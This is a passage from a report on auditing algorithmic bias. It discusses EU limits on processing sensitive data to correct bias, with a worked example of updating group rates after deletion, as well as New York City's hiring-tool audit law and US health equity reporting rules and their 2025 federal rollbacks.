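According to the National Law Review, the EU's two data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. Under the final conditions, the organisation must show that other data, such as anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

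Two of these conditions affect the proposals above. The ban on access by other parties seems to make it hard for an outside organisation to hold the labels, so a data trust would probably need another legal basis, such as people's consent. Under the deletion rule, an evaluator may no longer have the original labels when late ones arrive.

An evaluator who has kept the totals can still revise a finding after deleting the data. In the example, the clinic network could delete its labels after April 2027 and record only that 650 of 2,500 labelled patients in group B had invitations. If 1,000 more labels arrive over the next year and 295 of those patients had invitations, the new rate is 945 of 3,500, or 27%. The network could then delete the new labels too. However, it could not correct an old label or redefine the groups. It is also unclear whether processing late labels would still count as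 strictly necessary after the bias had been corrected.

#### New York's hiring audits and US health data

Under Local Law 144, an employer in New York City may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has assessed them within the past year. The published summary must include the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Most of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined were missing some of this data. But the law does not require the auditor to follow up rejected applicants or recalculate last year's ratios, or the employer to change a tool that performs badly.

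US health reporting by race has developed slowly. Gosciak and colleagues report that from 2016 states had to plan how to assess disparities in Medicaid, but the federal agency in charge delayed implementation, and reporting eventually became voluntary. As of June 2025, federal regulations were due to require states to report core quality measures by race from 2027. California requires hospitals to submit yearly equity reports with an action plan, with the first due in 2025. Yearly figures can show a trend if each year's labels are about equally complete.

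The federal government has withdrawn several related measures since January 2025. On his first day in office that year, President Trump revoked Executive Orders 13985 and 14035, which Andrus and Villeneuve had cited as sources of new demographic data collection. In April he told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects even without discriminatory intent, which weakens employers' and lenders' incentive to measure disparities. In August the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services dropped a measure that had asked hospitals whether they were prioritising health equity but had never required them to calculate a disparity. None of these steps repealed New York City's law or California's.
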